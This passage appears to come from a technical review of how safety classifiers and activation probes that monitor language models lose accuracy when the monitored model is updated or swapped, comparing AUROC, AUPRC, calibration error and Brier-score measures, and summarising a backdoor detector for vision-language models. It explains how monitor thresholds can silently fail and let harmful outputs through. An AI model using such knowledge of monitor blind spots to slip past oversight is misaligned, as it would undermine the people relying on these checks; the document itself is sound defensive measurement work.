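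The scores still mostly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.750 to 0.995. In 67 of the 72 cases, AUROC was higher than that of a simple classifier that looked only at the words in the prompts. Decisions at the old threshold were far less reliable. Accuracy, the share of all prompts on the correct side of the threshold, ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was 0.60 or less in 49 cases. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a probe that flags everything or nothing has an accuracy of 0.50.

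Lee and colleagues then measured how far the scores had moved by dividing the absolute change in the mean score by the standard deviation of the original scores. The rank correlation between this shift and accuracy was −0.80, so larger shifts tended to go with lower accuracy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from a misplaced threshold. Computing the shift takes no labels, only the same prompts scored on both models, so it could serve as an early warning.

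To see how much a new threshold could recover, they refitted the threshold without changing the probe. They set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of 100 harmless prompts, for a nominal FPR of 5%, and tested it on the other 100 harmless prompts and all 200 harmful ones. For comparison, they used the labels of those 300 test prompts to find the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on them. They did this for four of the six models.

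At two of the four depths in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the old threshold was 0.35 to 0.39 at one and 0.38 to 0.54 at the other. The best possible threshold reached as much as 0.97 on the same model. In some cases on other models, accuracy at the old threshold was just 0.33 or 0.34. A probe that flagged nothing would score 0.33, because 100 of the 300 prompts were harmless. Lee and colleagues give one third as the score of a classifier that always answers "harmless", but they don't state that the probe had stopped flagging prompts. It is fairly safe to infer that it had, because flagging everything would have scored 0.67, and a probe that still ranks prompts well could hardly reach 0.33 by flagging the wrong ones.

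If so, these cases are extreme versions of target (b). The achieved FPR would have been about 0%, well within any upper limit, while the probe caught almost no harmful prompts.

Refitting helped in most cases, but the amount varied widely. The table shows accuracy at the refitted threshold for three of the models, as a range over the three fine-tuning runs. Each column is a different probe depth, given as a share of the network's layers.

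| Model | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.76–0.83 |

Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it depends on the proportion of harmful prompts as well as on the two error rates. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so if the FPR was exactly 5%, Llama's accuracy range of 0.69 to 0.89 corresponds to a TPR of 56% to 86%. The comparison with the best possible threshold is also a little unfair to the refitted threshold, which had to stay near an FPR of 5%. Because most of the prompts were harmful, the threshold with the highest accuracy could produce many false alarms if it also detected more harmful prompts.

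The probe had also seen all of these prompts during training, so Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama, with separate prompts for training the probe, refitting the threshold and testing. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless prompts left unflagged. Its mean over four depths and three runs rose from 0.602 at the old threshold to 0.713 at the refitted one, so the gap between TPR and FPR roughly doubled, from 20 to 43 percentage points. The FPR at the refitted threshold ranged from 4% to 9% against the target of 5%. This implies a mean TPR of around 50%, so the probe still missed about half of the harmful prompts.

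Refitting can also lower accuracy. In the earlier test on Llama, it did so in four of the twelve cases and raised accuracy in the other eight. As a control, Lee and colleagues refitted the threshold on a version of Llama fine-tuned on harmless data, and balanced accuracy fell at all four depths, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that the two thresholds were set for different targets. The old one was apparently the probe's own cut-off from training, which balances the two kinds of error, while the refitted one was set for an FPR of 5%. When the model has barely changed, switching to a stricter target reduces detections and lowers balanced accuracy, even if the new threshold achieves exactly the intended FPR. Sampling error in a threshold based on 100 prompts may have added to the loss. An operator can avoid the mismatch in targets by refitting to the old threshold's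 nominal FPR, so that the two measurements differ only in which model supplied the scores.

### A threshold that transferred well

Some thresholds do transfer well. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) moved a threshold between three vision-language models (InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL) with hardly any loss. Their detector looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. It gives each model a single score, whereas the classifiers discussed so far score individual prompts or responses.

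The detector shows the model 100 ordinary photographs and has it describe each one twice, first with its tendency to mention things that aren't in the picture increased, then with that tendency reduced. It collects the words that occur only in the first description. The score is the most common word's share of these words minus the second most common word's share. The gap is wider in a backdoored model because the attacker's target word, such as "dog", keeps turning up, whereas a clean model's invented words vary from picture to picture.

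Guo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.023, the value with the highest accuracy on versions of LLaVA-NeXT with one type of backdoor. They then tested it on 24 clean and 24 backdoored versions of each of three models. For the same type of backdoor, accuracy was 93.75% on InternVL2.5, 97.92% on LLaVA-NeXT and 95.83% on Qwen3-VL. Setting the threshold on either of the other two models gave the same accuracies. Changing the type of backdoor used to set the threshold also made little difference. On LLaVA-NeXT, it changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points, or two of the 48 versions.

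Guo and colleagues conjecture that amplifying the invented words moves the scores of clean and backdoored models further apart, so the exact threshold matters less. Their data fit this, since most scores lie in two clusters with few in between, and the threshold falls in the gap. For this type of backdoor, fitting the threshold separately on each of the three models gives 0.023, 0.025 and 0.026. Switching between these thresholds does not change accuracy if no scores lie between them.

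The kind of score probably helps too. A difference between two word shares means the same thing in every model and always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a linear probe's score has no fixed scale because it depends on one model's activations. This suggests that thresholds may transfer between models better when scores are built from a model's observable behaviour than from its internals, although the guard models in earlier sections show that reading text doesn't guarantee this.

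However, part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured success. Guo and colleagues placed their threshold between the clusters to maximise accuracy, while operators of safety classifiers usually place theirs far out in the tail of the harmless scores. Changes in that tail barely affect accuracy. Suppose two equally sized classes have normally distributed scores with means six standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them. If every score rises by one standard deviation, accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 98.9%, but the FPR rises about 17-fold, from 0.13% to 2.3%.

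Testing 24 clean models could not have revealed such a rise either. At the threshold of 0.023, the detector wrongly flagged two clean versions of InternVL2.5, one of LLaVA-NeXT and two of Qwen3-VL, which are FPRs of 8.3%, 4.2% and 8.3%. The difference between the higher and lower rates is a single model. The experiment gives good evidence that the threshold still separates most backdoored models from most clean ones, but almost no evidence that it would keep the FPR at 1%.

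## What AUPRC and AUROC can and cannot show about the old threshold

AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, each summarize a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds in one number. Both depend only on how the scores rank the items. An operator can use them to check whether a classifier still separates harmful from harmless items on a new model. But neither depends on where the old threshold lies, so neither can show how the classifier now performs at that threshold.

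### Both areas from ten ranked items

Suppose a test set has three harmful and seven harmless items. The table ranks them by score on a source model and on a target model that scores every item 2 points higher.

| Rank | Item | Source score | Target score | Harmless items ranked below | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 9.1 | 11.1 | 7 | 1/1 |
| 2 | Harmless | 8.4 | 10.4 | | |
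| 3 | Harmful | 7.9 | 9.9 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Harmless | 6.8 | 8.8 | | |
| 5 | Harmless | 6.1 | 8.1 | | |
| 6 | Harmful | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 3/6 |
| 7 | Harmless | 4.2 | 6.2 | | |
| 8 | Harmless | 3.0 | 5.0 | | |
| 9 | Harmless | 1.7 | 3.7 | | |
| 10 | Harmless | 0.6 | 2.6 | | |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a harmful item with a harmless one. The harmful item has the higher score in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

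To compute AUPRC, we lower the threshold past one item at a time and record the precision and recall at each step. Recall rises only when the threshold passes a harmful item, by a third each time. The usual estimate of the area under the resulting curve, called average precision, is the mean of the precisions at those three steps, (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 = 0.72. Other methods connect the curve's points differently and give slightly different areas, so two AUPRCs are comparable only if the same method produced both.

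With a threshold of 7, the classifier flags the top three items on the source model, for a true positive rate (TPR) of 67% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 14%. On the target model, it flags the top six, and the FPR triples to 43%. The AUROC is still 0.81 and the AUPRC is still 0.72.

### Why a shift in scores changes neither area

The same thing happens whenever the new score is a strictly increasing function g of the old score s, meaning that a higher old score always gives a higher new one.

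1. For any two items x and y, g(s(x)) > g(s(y)) exactly when s(x) > s(y), and equal scores stay equal. Every comparison between a harmful and a harmless item therefore has the same result as before, so AUROC stays the same.
2. For any threshold t, the items with s > t are exactly the items with g(s) > g(t). Lowering the threshold from top to bottom therefore flags the same sets of items in the same order. Each set has the same precision and recall as before, so the precision-recall curve and its area stay the same.

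The proof covers any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, including shifts and stretches. It also covers the TPR at a refitted threshold, because refitting moves the threshold from t to g(t), but not the TPR at a transferred threshold, which stays at t. In the ten-item example, a threshold of 7 on the target flags the items that a threshold of 5 would flag on the source.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common rule is to choose more extensive surgery when this probability is at least 10%. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC of 0.91 or its AUPRC of 0.89. But no patient could then have a probability above 1%, so no patient would meet the threshold for more extensive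 surgery.

The function has to be *strictly* increasing. If an update pushes many scores up to the same maximum value, it erases the order among those items, and both AUPRC and AUROC can change.

### What the areas do detect, and where they differ

AUPRC and AUROC both fall when the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap more. The next table gives both metrics for the worked example from the earlier sections. Targets (a), (b) and (c) only shift or stretch the scores, while (d) halves the distance between the two classes.

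| Model | AUROC | AUPRC, 50% harmful | AUPRC, 10% harmful | AUPRC, 1% harmful | AUPRC, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, (a), (b) and (c) | 0.983 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Either AUPRC or AUROC reveals (d), but neither reveals (a), (b) or (c). Checking the FPR reveals those three but not (d). If there is a clear fall in either area on the same test items, refitting the threshold will probably not be enough.

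The last row shows the first difference between the two areas. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, because its precision at every threshold equals the prevalence on average, while its AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence. An AUPRC from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to production. The same classifier has an AUPRC of 0.98 when half the items are harmful and 0.38 when one in a thousand is.

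The second difference is in how much each mistake counts. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of FPR(t)/F(t)

Each mean is over the scores t of the harmful items, π is the prevalence, and F(t) is the share of all items flagged at threshold t. In the ten-item list, the FPRs at the three harmful items are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their mean is 4/21, so the AUROC is again 17/21. AUPRC first divides each FPR by the share of items flagged at that point (10%, 30% and 60%), so a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC more than one further down.

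Swapping the items at ranks 2 and 3 of the list puts a harmful item above a harmless one, and so does swapping those at ranks 5 and 6. Either swap alone raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86, but the first raises AUPRC by 0.11 and the second by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping any two neighbours where a harmless item ranks above a harmful one adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC the higher the pair is in the list.

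AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. In the worked example, the classifier's TPR on the source model is at most 75% at those FPRs. If it caught nothing there, its AUROC would fall by less than 0.0075. Most of the average comes from FPRs above 10%, where a service with a million harmless requests a day would flag at least 100,000 of them.

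### The dispute over rare positives

Many textbooks and reviews recommend precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace this advice to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which was mainly about how points on ROC and precision-recall curves correspond. Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when negatives far outnumber positives, because many extra false positives may barely change the false positive rate.

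In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulate a classifier that catches 500 of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it produces 160 false positives, and about three in four flags are correct. With 10,000 negatives, it produces 1,600 false positives and only about one in four flags is correct, but the ROC curve is the same.

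Their other argument does not depend on prevalence. They simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.8 but make their mistakes in different parts of the ranking. Their score distributions imply that at an FPR of 1%, one classifier catches 32% of positives and the other catches 4%. AUPRC correctly ranks the first higher.

The two areas can also rank classifiers differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for microRNA genes on a set with 111 genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886 compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but its AUPRC was about half of MiRFinder's, 0.054 compared with 0.106.

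McDermott and colleagues reply that the choice should depend on which mistakes do more harm, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the greater concern, as when only the top few drug candidates go on to expensive tests. For uses where misses are worse, such as cancer screening, they recommend AUROC, because the threshold will be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking matter less. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how the models will be used.

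A search of over 1.5 million papers found 424 that call AUPRC the better measure for rare positives. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most common citation is Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative but did not claim that the area under it is the better summary.

Another objection to AUPRC is that it can favor groups where positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positives at 5% in one and 1% in the other. They repeatedly tried random changes to a ranking and kept the one with the best AUPRC. The classifier improved for the first group and got worse for the second. When they chose by AUROC instead, it improved for both. A safety team that tuned a classifier by AUPRC could likewise improve it for topics or languages where attacks are common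 and neglect the others.

Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. Richardson and colleagues answer Saito and Rehmsmeier's second argument with the partial AUROC, which covers only low FPRs, such as those up to 10%. In their simulations, the partial AUROC distinguished two classifiers of this kind and, unlike AUPRC, stayed the same when the prevalence changed. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas too, because setting the lowest acceptable rate requires considering prevalence and the consequences of errors.

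The disagreement continues. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, still warns that AUROC can be misleading when positives are very rare, and Guéneau and colleagues repeat that a small FPR can still leave many false positives among the flagged items.

Both sides agree on the arithmetic, and each is right about a different use. AUPRC reasonably suits a classifier that blocks users at a strict threshold, because it emphasizes the top of the ranking. AUROC is the better guide for a loose first stage that only sends items to a second check, where misses matter more. McDermott and colleagues distinguish comparing models in the abstract from deployment, where the costs and the use are known. An operator with a threshold in production is in the second situation and can measure the two error rates directly. The dispute hardly matters for deciding whether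 that threshold still holds, because a shift in scores leaves AUROC, partial AUROC and AUPRC unchanged.

### Comparing AUPRC between models

If both models get the same prompts, the prevalence stays the same for a classifier that reads prompts, but it can change for one that reads responses, because some models produce harmful responses far more often than others. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos gave six models the same prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A guard model classified 12.2% of Mistral 7B's responses as unsafe, but only 2.0% of Qwen2.5 3B's.

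Suppose the classifier from the worked example separated harmful from harmless responses equally well on both models. Its AUPRC would be 0.92 at Mistral's rate of harmful responses and 0.76 at Qwen's. An operator who moved from Mistral to Qwen might conclude that the classifier had become worse, when the only change was that Qwen produced harmful responses less often.

AUPRC can also rise when the classifier separates harmful from harmless responses less well, and mistaking this for an improvement is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Suppose the operator moves from Qwen to Mistral, the distance between the harmful and harmless means falls from 3 standard deviations to 2.5, and harmful responses become six times as common. The TPR at a threshold refitted to a 1% FPR falls from 75% to 57%, and AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961. But AUPRC rises from 0.76 to 0.84 because harmful responses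 are more common.

AUPRC still depends on prevalence after correction for the random baseline. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling between the baseline and 1. Each time, the size of the remaining prevalence effect depended on the classifier. With the equally good classifier above, subtracting gives 0.80 on Mistral and 0.74 on Qwen, while dividing gives 7.5 and 38.

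Using the same prevalence for both models, ideally the one expected in production, works better. The operator measures TPR and FPR at each threshold, calculates precision from them with the formula given earlier, and takes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. The comparison still measures only how well the classifier separates the two classes on each model.

### Pooling both models' scores

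AUPRC and AUROC can reflect a shift in scores only when a single ranking includes both models' scores. This can happen by accident, for example when a monitoring dashboard combines traffic from the old and new models during a gradual rollout.

A test set with equal numbers of items from the source model and from target (a), whose scores are all 1 higher, has an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.983 for either model alone. The pooled figure is an average over all harmful–harmless pairs. In half of the pairs, both items come from the same model, and the harmful item scores higher 98.3% of the time. In a quarter, the harmful item comes from the target and the harmless one from the source, so the means are 4 standard deviations apart instead of 3, and the harmful item scores higher 99.8% of the time. In the last quarter, the harmful item comes from the source and the harmless one from the target,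 so the means are only 2 standard deviations apart, and the harmful item scores higher 92.1% of the time.

The pooled AUROC falls by only 0.012, while the FPR on the target rises ninefold. If the target handled 10% of the traffic, the pooled AUROC would be 0.979, a drop of 0.004 that few people would investigate. AUPRC falls more, from 0.68 to 0.57 at 1% prevalence with the pool split equally, because the shifted harmless items move into the top of the ranking.

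Neither figure shows what has gone wrong. Pooling the source with target (b), whose scores are all 1 lower, gives exactly the same AUPRC and AUROC, even though the FPR on that target is nearly zero and the classifier misses 63% of its attacks. A single model with slightly less separation (2.69 standard deviations instead of 3) would also have an AUROC of 0.971, but would need a different remedy. Counting the flagged harmless items separately for each model is more informative.

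### Moving a probe between different models

An ordinary probe usually can't be moved from one model family to another, because the models' activations may differ in number and have unrelated meanings. Bakker and Louizos tried moving one between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. The AUROC averaged 0.50, no better than guessing.

Their solution is to describe each item by how much it resembles a fixed set of examples, called anchors. In the safety experiments it works like this:

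1. Choose 600 prompts as anchors and use the same ones, in the same order, for every model.
2. Run each anchor through a model and join the activations from all its layers into one long list, taken at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B the list has 131,072 numbers.
3. For each token of a response to be checked, make the same kind of list and measure its angle to each of the 600 anchor lists. Average the resulting 600 angles over the response.
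4. Train a linear probe on these 600 numbers, using labelled responses from the source model, and then freeze it.
5. On the target model, run the anchors once, calculate the 600 angles for each new response, and apply the frozen probe.

Every model yields 600 numbers with the same meaning, whatever its size. Angles also stay the same if a model's activations all rotate together or grow by a common factor, two changes that harm an ordinary probe. The target model needs no labels or retraining.

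The safety experiments used six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B. Each generated responses to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real user conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses safe or unsafe, and the probes learned to predict those labels, so the "harmful" class consists of the responses Llama Guard labelled unsafe. A fifth of the responses served as the test set.

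| Probe | BeaverTails AUROC | BeaverTails recall at 10% FPR | Toxic-chat AUROC | Toxic-chat recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 0.965 | 86% | 0.886 | 69% |
| Anchored, same model | 0.949 | 82% | 0.875 | 66% |
| Anchored, from another model (average) | 0.811 | 55% | 0.816 | 48% |
| Anchored, from a selected model | 0.864 | 64% | 0.836 | 53% |

In the last row, which Bakker and Louizos call "calibrated" transfer, they choose a source probe for each target by testing the five available probes on one another's models and picking the one with the highest average AUROC. This selection uses no labels from the target and doesn't calibrate probabilities or a threshold.

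By their measure, selected probes kept 85% of the amount by which same-model AUROC exceeds the 0.5 of random guessing, averaged over the two datasets. The loss looks larger in recall. On BeaverTails, the share of unsafe responses missed at a 10% FPR doubles from 18% to about 36%, while AUROC falls by less than 0.09. This difference is expected because AUROC gives most of its weight to higher FPRs.

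The recall figures don't answer an operator's question either, although they look closer to it. Bakker and Louizos define the metric as the TPR at a fixed FPR of 10%, and they split tied scores at the boundary to reach exactly that rate. They therefore almost certainly refitted the threshold to each target's own test scores, and they report no achieved FPR for a transferred threshold. The study shows that a frozen probe can often still rank another model's responses, but not whether its old threshold would flag 1% or 40% of the harmless ones.

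In a side experiment, Bakker and Louizos standardised the probes' inputs with means and spreads from the target's anchors instead of the source model's, and the AUROC of linear probes changed by at most about 0.01. But for a linear probe, changing the means adds the same constant to every score. However large that constant is, it has no effect on AUROC, yet it shifts every score relative to a fixed threshold. The small change in AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

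Small neural-network probes were much more sensitive to the mismatch. With the source's statistics, their scores saturated, and AUROC averaged only 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.63 on Toxic-chat. With statistics from the target's anchors, AUROC rose to 0.77 and 0.78. The mismatch lowered AUROC because it did more than shift these probes' scores.

### Newer models and very few unsafe responses

Bakker and Louizos also applied the selected probes to three models outside the original six. For comparison, they trained new anchored probes on each of these models.

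| Target model | Dataset | Unsafe responses | AUROC, new probe | AUROC, transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 |

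AUROC shows that the old probe transferred poorly to Gemma and GPT-OSS. A new probe on Gemma reaches 0.86 or 0.87, so the information is still there, but the old probe no longer detects it well. Moving the threshold can't fix that. GPT-OSS is different on Toxic-chat, where even a new probe reaches only 0.73.

However, the BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. With 200 test responses, a rate of 1.0% means about two unsafe ones, and one of the three OLMo test sets had none, which left its AUROC undefined. The standard error for the transferred probe on GPT-OSS is 0.126, so its score of 0.575 could easily be due to chance. Safer models make this problem worse because they produce fewer harmful responses for checking the monitor.

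The low rates would also distort AUPRC, so AUROC was the right choice for comparing these models. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.12 on Mistral's BeaverTails responses and 0.01 on OLMo's. AUPRC could therefore fall steeply from Mistral to OLMo even if the probe worked equally well on both.

Bakker and Louizos also used Duan's set-up to test probes on models that are updated rather than replaced. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, then applied probes trained before the update. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. The AUROC of anchored probes fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3B model and by at most 0.012 on the 7B model. Like Duan, they count a probe as stale when its AUROC has dropped by 0.05 or more. By this rule, a probe whose scores have all risen by the same amount is never stale, even if it now flags every harmless prompt.

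## What calibration error shows and when it misses the failure

Unlike AUROC and AUPRC, calibration error can detect a shift in scores, because it depends on their values and not only their order. It treats each score as a predicted probability of harm and compares the predictions with how often harm occurs. If every score rises by the same amount, the predictions become too high and calibration error grows. But when harmful items are rare, as they are in most real traffic, the usual measure barely changes under some of the worst failures.

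### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an operator sorts labelled items into bins by their predicted probability of harm. In each bin, the operator compares the mean prediction with the share of items that are harmful, then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

The sum is over the bins, where n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number of items, o_b is the share of items in the bin that are harmful, and p_b is the mean predicted probability for all items in the bin. The table gives an example with 100 items and five bins of equal width, two of which are empty.

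| Bin | Items | Mean prediction | Harmful items | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09.

For a probe, the operator must first convert the raw score into a probability with a formula fitted on labelled data, for example by Platt scaling. To check an old threshold, the operator must keep the formula fitted on the source model. Refitting it on the target would correct the predicted probabilities and lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but leave the old threshold on the raw scores as wrong as before.

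### A second measure with the same name

Most studies of guard models use a different version of ECE. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare a guard's accuracy with its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. A 0.1 probability of harm therefore counts as 0.9 confidence in "harmless".

In the table above, this puts the first and last rows in the same bin. Together they hold 80 items with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 73 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.91. The gap nearly disappears, and the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The classifier overstated the probability of harm in both rows, so its confidence was too low for the harmless items and too high for the harmful ones, and the two errors mostly cancel out.

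The confidence version also assumes that the classifier's answer changes at a probability of 0.5, but operators rarely set the threshold there. In the earlier worked example, the threshold of 2.326 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 11% when 1% of items are harmful. The classifier would flag an item at 20% in production, but the confidence version of ECE would count it as a "harmless" answer. The version based on the probability of harm is better for checking a threshold, so "ECE" below means that version unless stated otherwise.

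### Bins and sample size

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated classifier puts ten items in a bin at a probability of 0.5, the observed share will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. With 1,000 items, the average difference is 0.013. Bins with few items therefore raise ECE. Wide bins can lower it, because predictions that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin.

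*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of test items. Even with that number of bins, the bound on the bias shrinks only as the cube root of the number of items grows, so halving the bound takes eight times as many items.

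Bin placement also matters, especially when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, about 98% of the worked example's items fall into the lowest of ten equal-width bins. If each bin holds a tenth of the items, the 1.7% of items above the threshold share the top bin with many that score well below it. Either way, ECE gives little information about the scores near the threshold.

On balanced data, the choice of bin can make little difference. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and computed the confidence version of ECE with both kinds of bin. The two results differed by at most 0.003, much less than the sampling error, since the 95% interval for one model ran from 0.105 to 0.153. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second classifier to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct given the first classifier's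 output.

### ECE in the worked example

Suppose the operator fits the probabilities perfectly on the source model. For a prevalence π, the predicted log-odds of harm for an item with score s are

3s − 4.5 + ln(π / (1 − π))

The operator then uses this formula unchanged on the four target models. The ECE values below are approximate and apply to very many items and very narrow bins. In each column, prevalence is the same on the source and the target.

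| Model | FPR | TPR | ECE, 50% harmful | ECE, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| (a) All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| (b) All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| (c) All scores double | 12% | 97% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.007 |

On a balanced test set, ECE clearly responds to all four changes, which neither AUROC nor the false positive rate (FPR) does on its own. However, ECE doesn't show which change has happened. Targets (a) and (b) have the same ECE, although one overwhelms reviewers with false alarms and the other misses most attacks.

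At 1% prevalence, the two targets that miss the most attacks have the lowest expected calibration errors (ECEs). On target (b), the true positive rate has halved, yet the ECE is only 0.008 (0.8%). Liu and colleagues describe an ECE above 10% as typically considered poor. None of the four targets exceeds that level, not even (a), which produces nine times the intended number of false alarms.

### Why missed attacks barely register

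The value for (b) has a simple explanation. If the predictions in every bin are too low, all the gaps have the same sign. ECE is then the overall share of harmful items minus the mean prediction:

ECE = π − mean prediction

Since the mean prediction can't be negative, ECE can't exceed the prevalence. On (b), the mean prediction is about 0.23% and 1% of items are harmful, so the ECE is about 0.008. Even if the classifier gave every attack a probability of zero, the ECE would be at most 0.01.

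The limit also applies when only some predictions are too low. In any bin, the observed share can exceed the mean prediction by at most the observed share itself, and the observed shares, weighted by bin size, sum to the prevalence π. Predictions that are too low therefore contribute at most π to the ECE. In (d) most predictions are too low, so its ECE is small as well.

Predictions that are too high can raise ECE much further than predictions that are too low. On (a), the mean prediction rises to nearly 5%, and subtracting 1% gives an ECE of nearly 4%. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, an operator using ECE to detect missed attacks would have to notice changes smaller than 0.001, well below the sampling error of most test sets.

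ECE can also rise when nothing is wrong with the threshold. Suppose the operator fits the probabilities on a balanced test set and then measures ECE on traffic in which 1% of items are harmful. The model, classifier and threshold are the same, so FPR and TPR don't change. But every prediction is now too high, and the mean prediction is about 11% instead of 1%. ECE rises from 0 to about 0.1, more than in any of the four real failures at that prevalence.

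A low ECE doesn't guarantee good detection either. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that predicts the overall average for every item. Its calibration error is zero, but it gives every item the same score, so it can't separate any two of them. Target (d) is a less extreme case. If the operator refits the probabilities on (d), the ECE drops to zero, but a threshold at the old predicted probability then gives an FPR of about 0.8% and a TPR of about 18%.

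### Separating calibration from separation

The Brier score avoids some of these problems. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. In the 100-item example, if all predictions in a row equal the row's mean, the Brier score is 0.122.

The Brier score, like other proper scoring rules, splits into two parts, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the true probability for items given that prediction. Refinement loss is the error that would remain if every prediction equalled that true probability. In the example, calibration loss is about 0.012 and refinement loss is about 0.111.

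An operator can estimate the calibration part by fitting a new formula from scores to probabilities and measuring how much the Brier score improves. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines calibration loss this way. It also points out that ordinary ECE contains a fitted formula, because replacing each prediction with the observed share in its bin is a crude method of recalibration. A smooth formula removes the need for bins. Any new formula should be fitted and tested on separate labelled items, since using the same ones for both would exaggerate the improvement.

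The two parts can tell a misplaced threshold from a weaker classifier. The approximate values for the worked example at 50% prevalence are:

| Model | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| (a) or (b), a shift of 1 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 0.062 | 0.155 | 0.217 |

Calibration loss is similar in all the targets shown, but refinement loss stays at 0.049 after a shift and triples in (d). The comparison is like the one between actual and minimum detection cost in speaker recognition, but it covers the whole range of predictions instead of one threshold.

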